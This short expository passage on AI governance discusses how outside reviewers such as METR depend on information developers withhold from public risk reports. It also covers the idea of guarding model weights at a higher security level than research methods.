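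Outside scrutiny often depends on information that developers withhold from the public. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had access to five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February risk report, and to answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers without that access have to trust the reviewers. In its August report, Anthropic listed ten measures that protect its weights. It withheld caveats about six of them and did not say which six.

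Developers can avoid some of these drawbacks by guarding weights more strictly than methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 protection for its weights but only level 2 for its methods. The company would leave many of its methods exposed to capable spies, but it could protect the finished model without imposing the harshest restrictions on its researchers.
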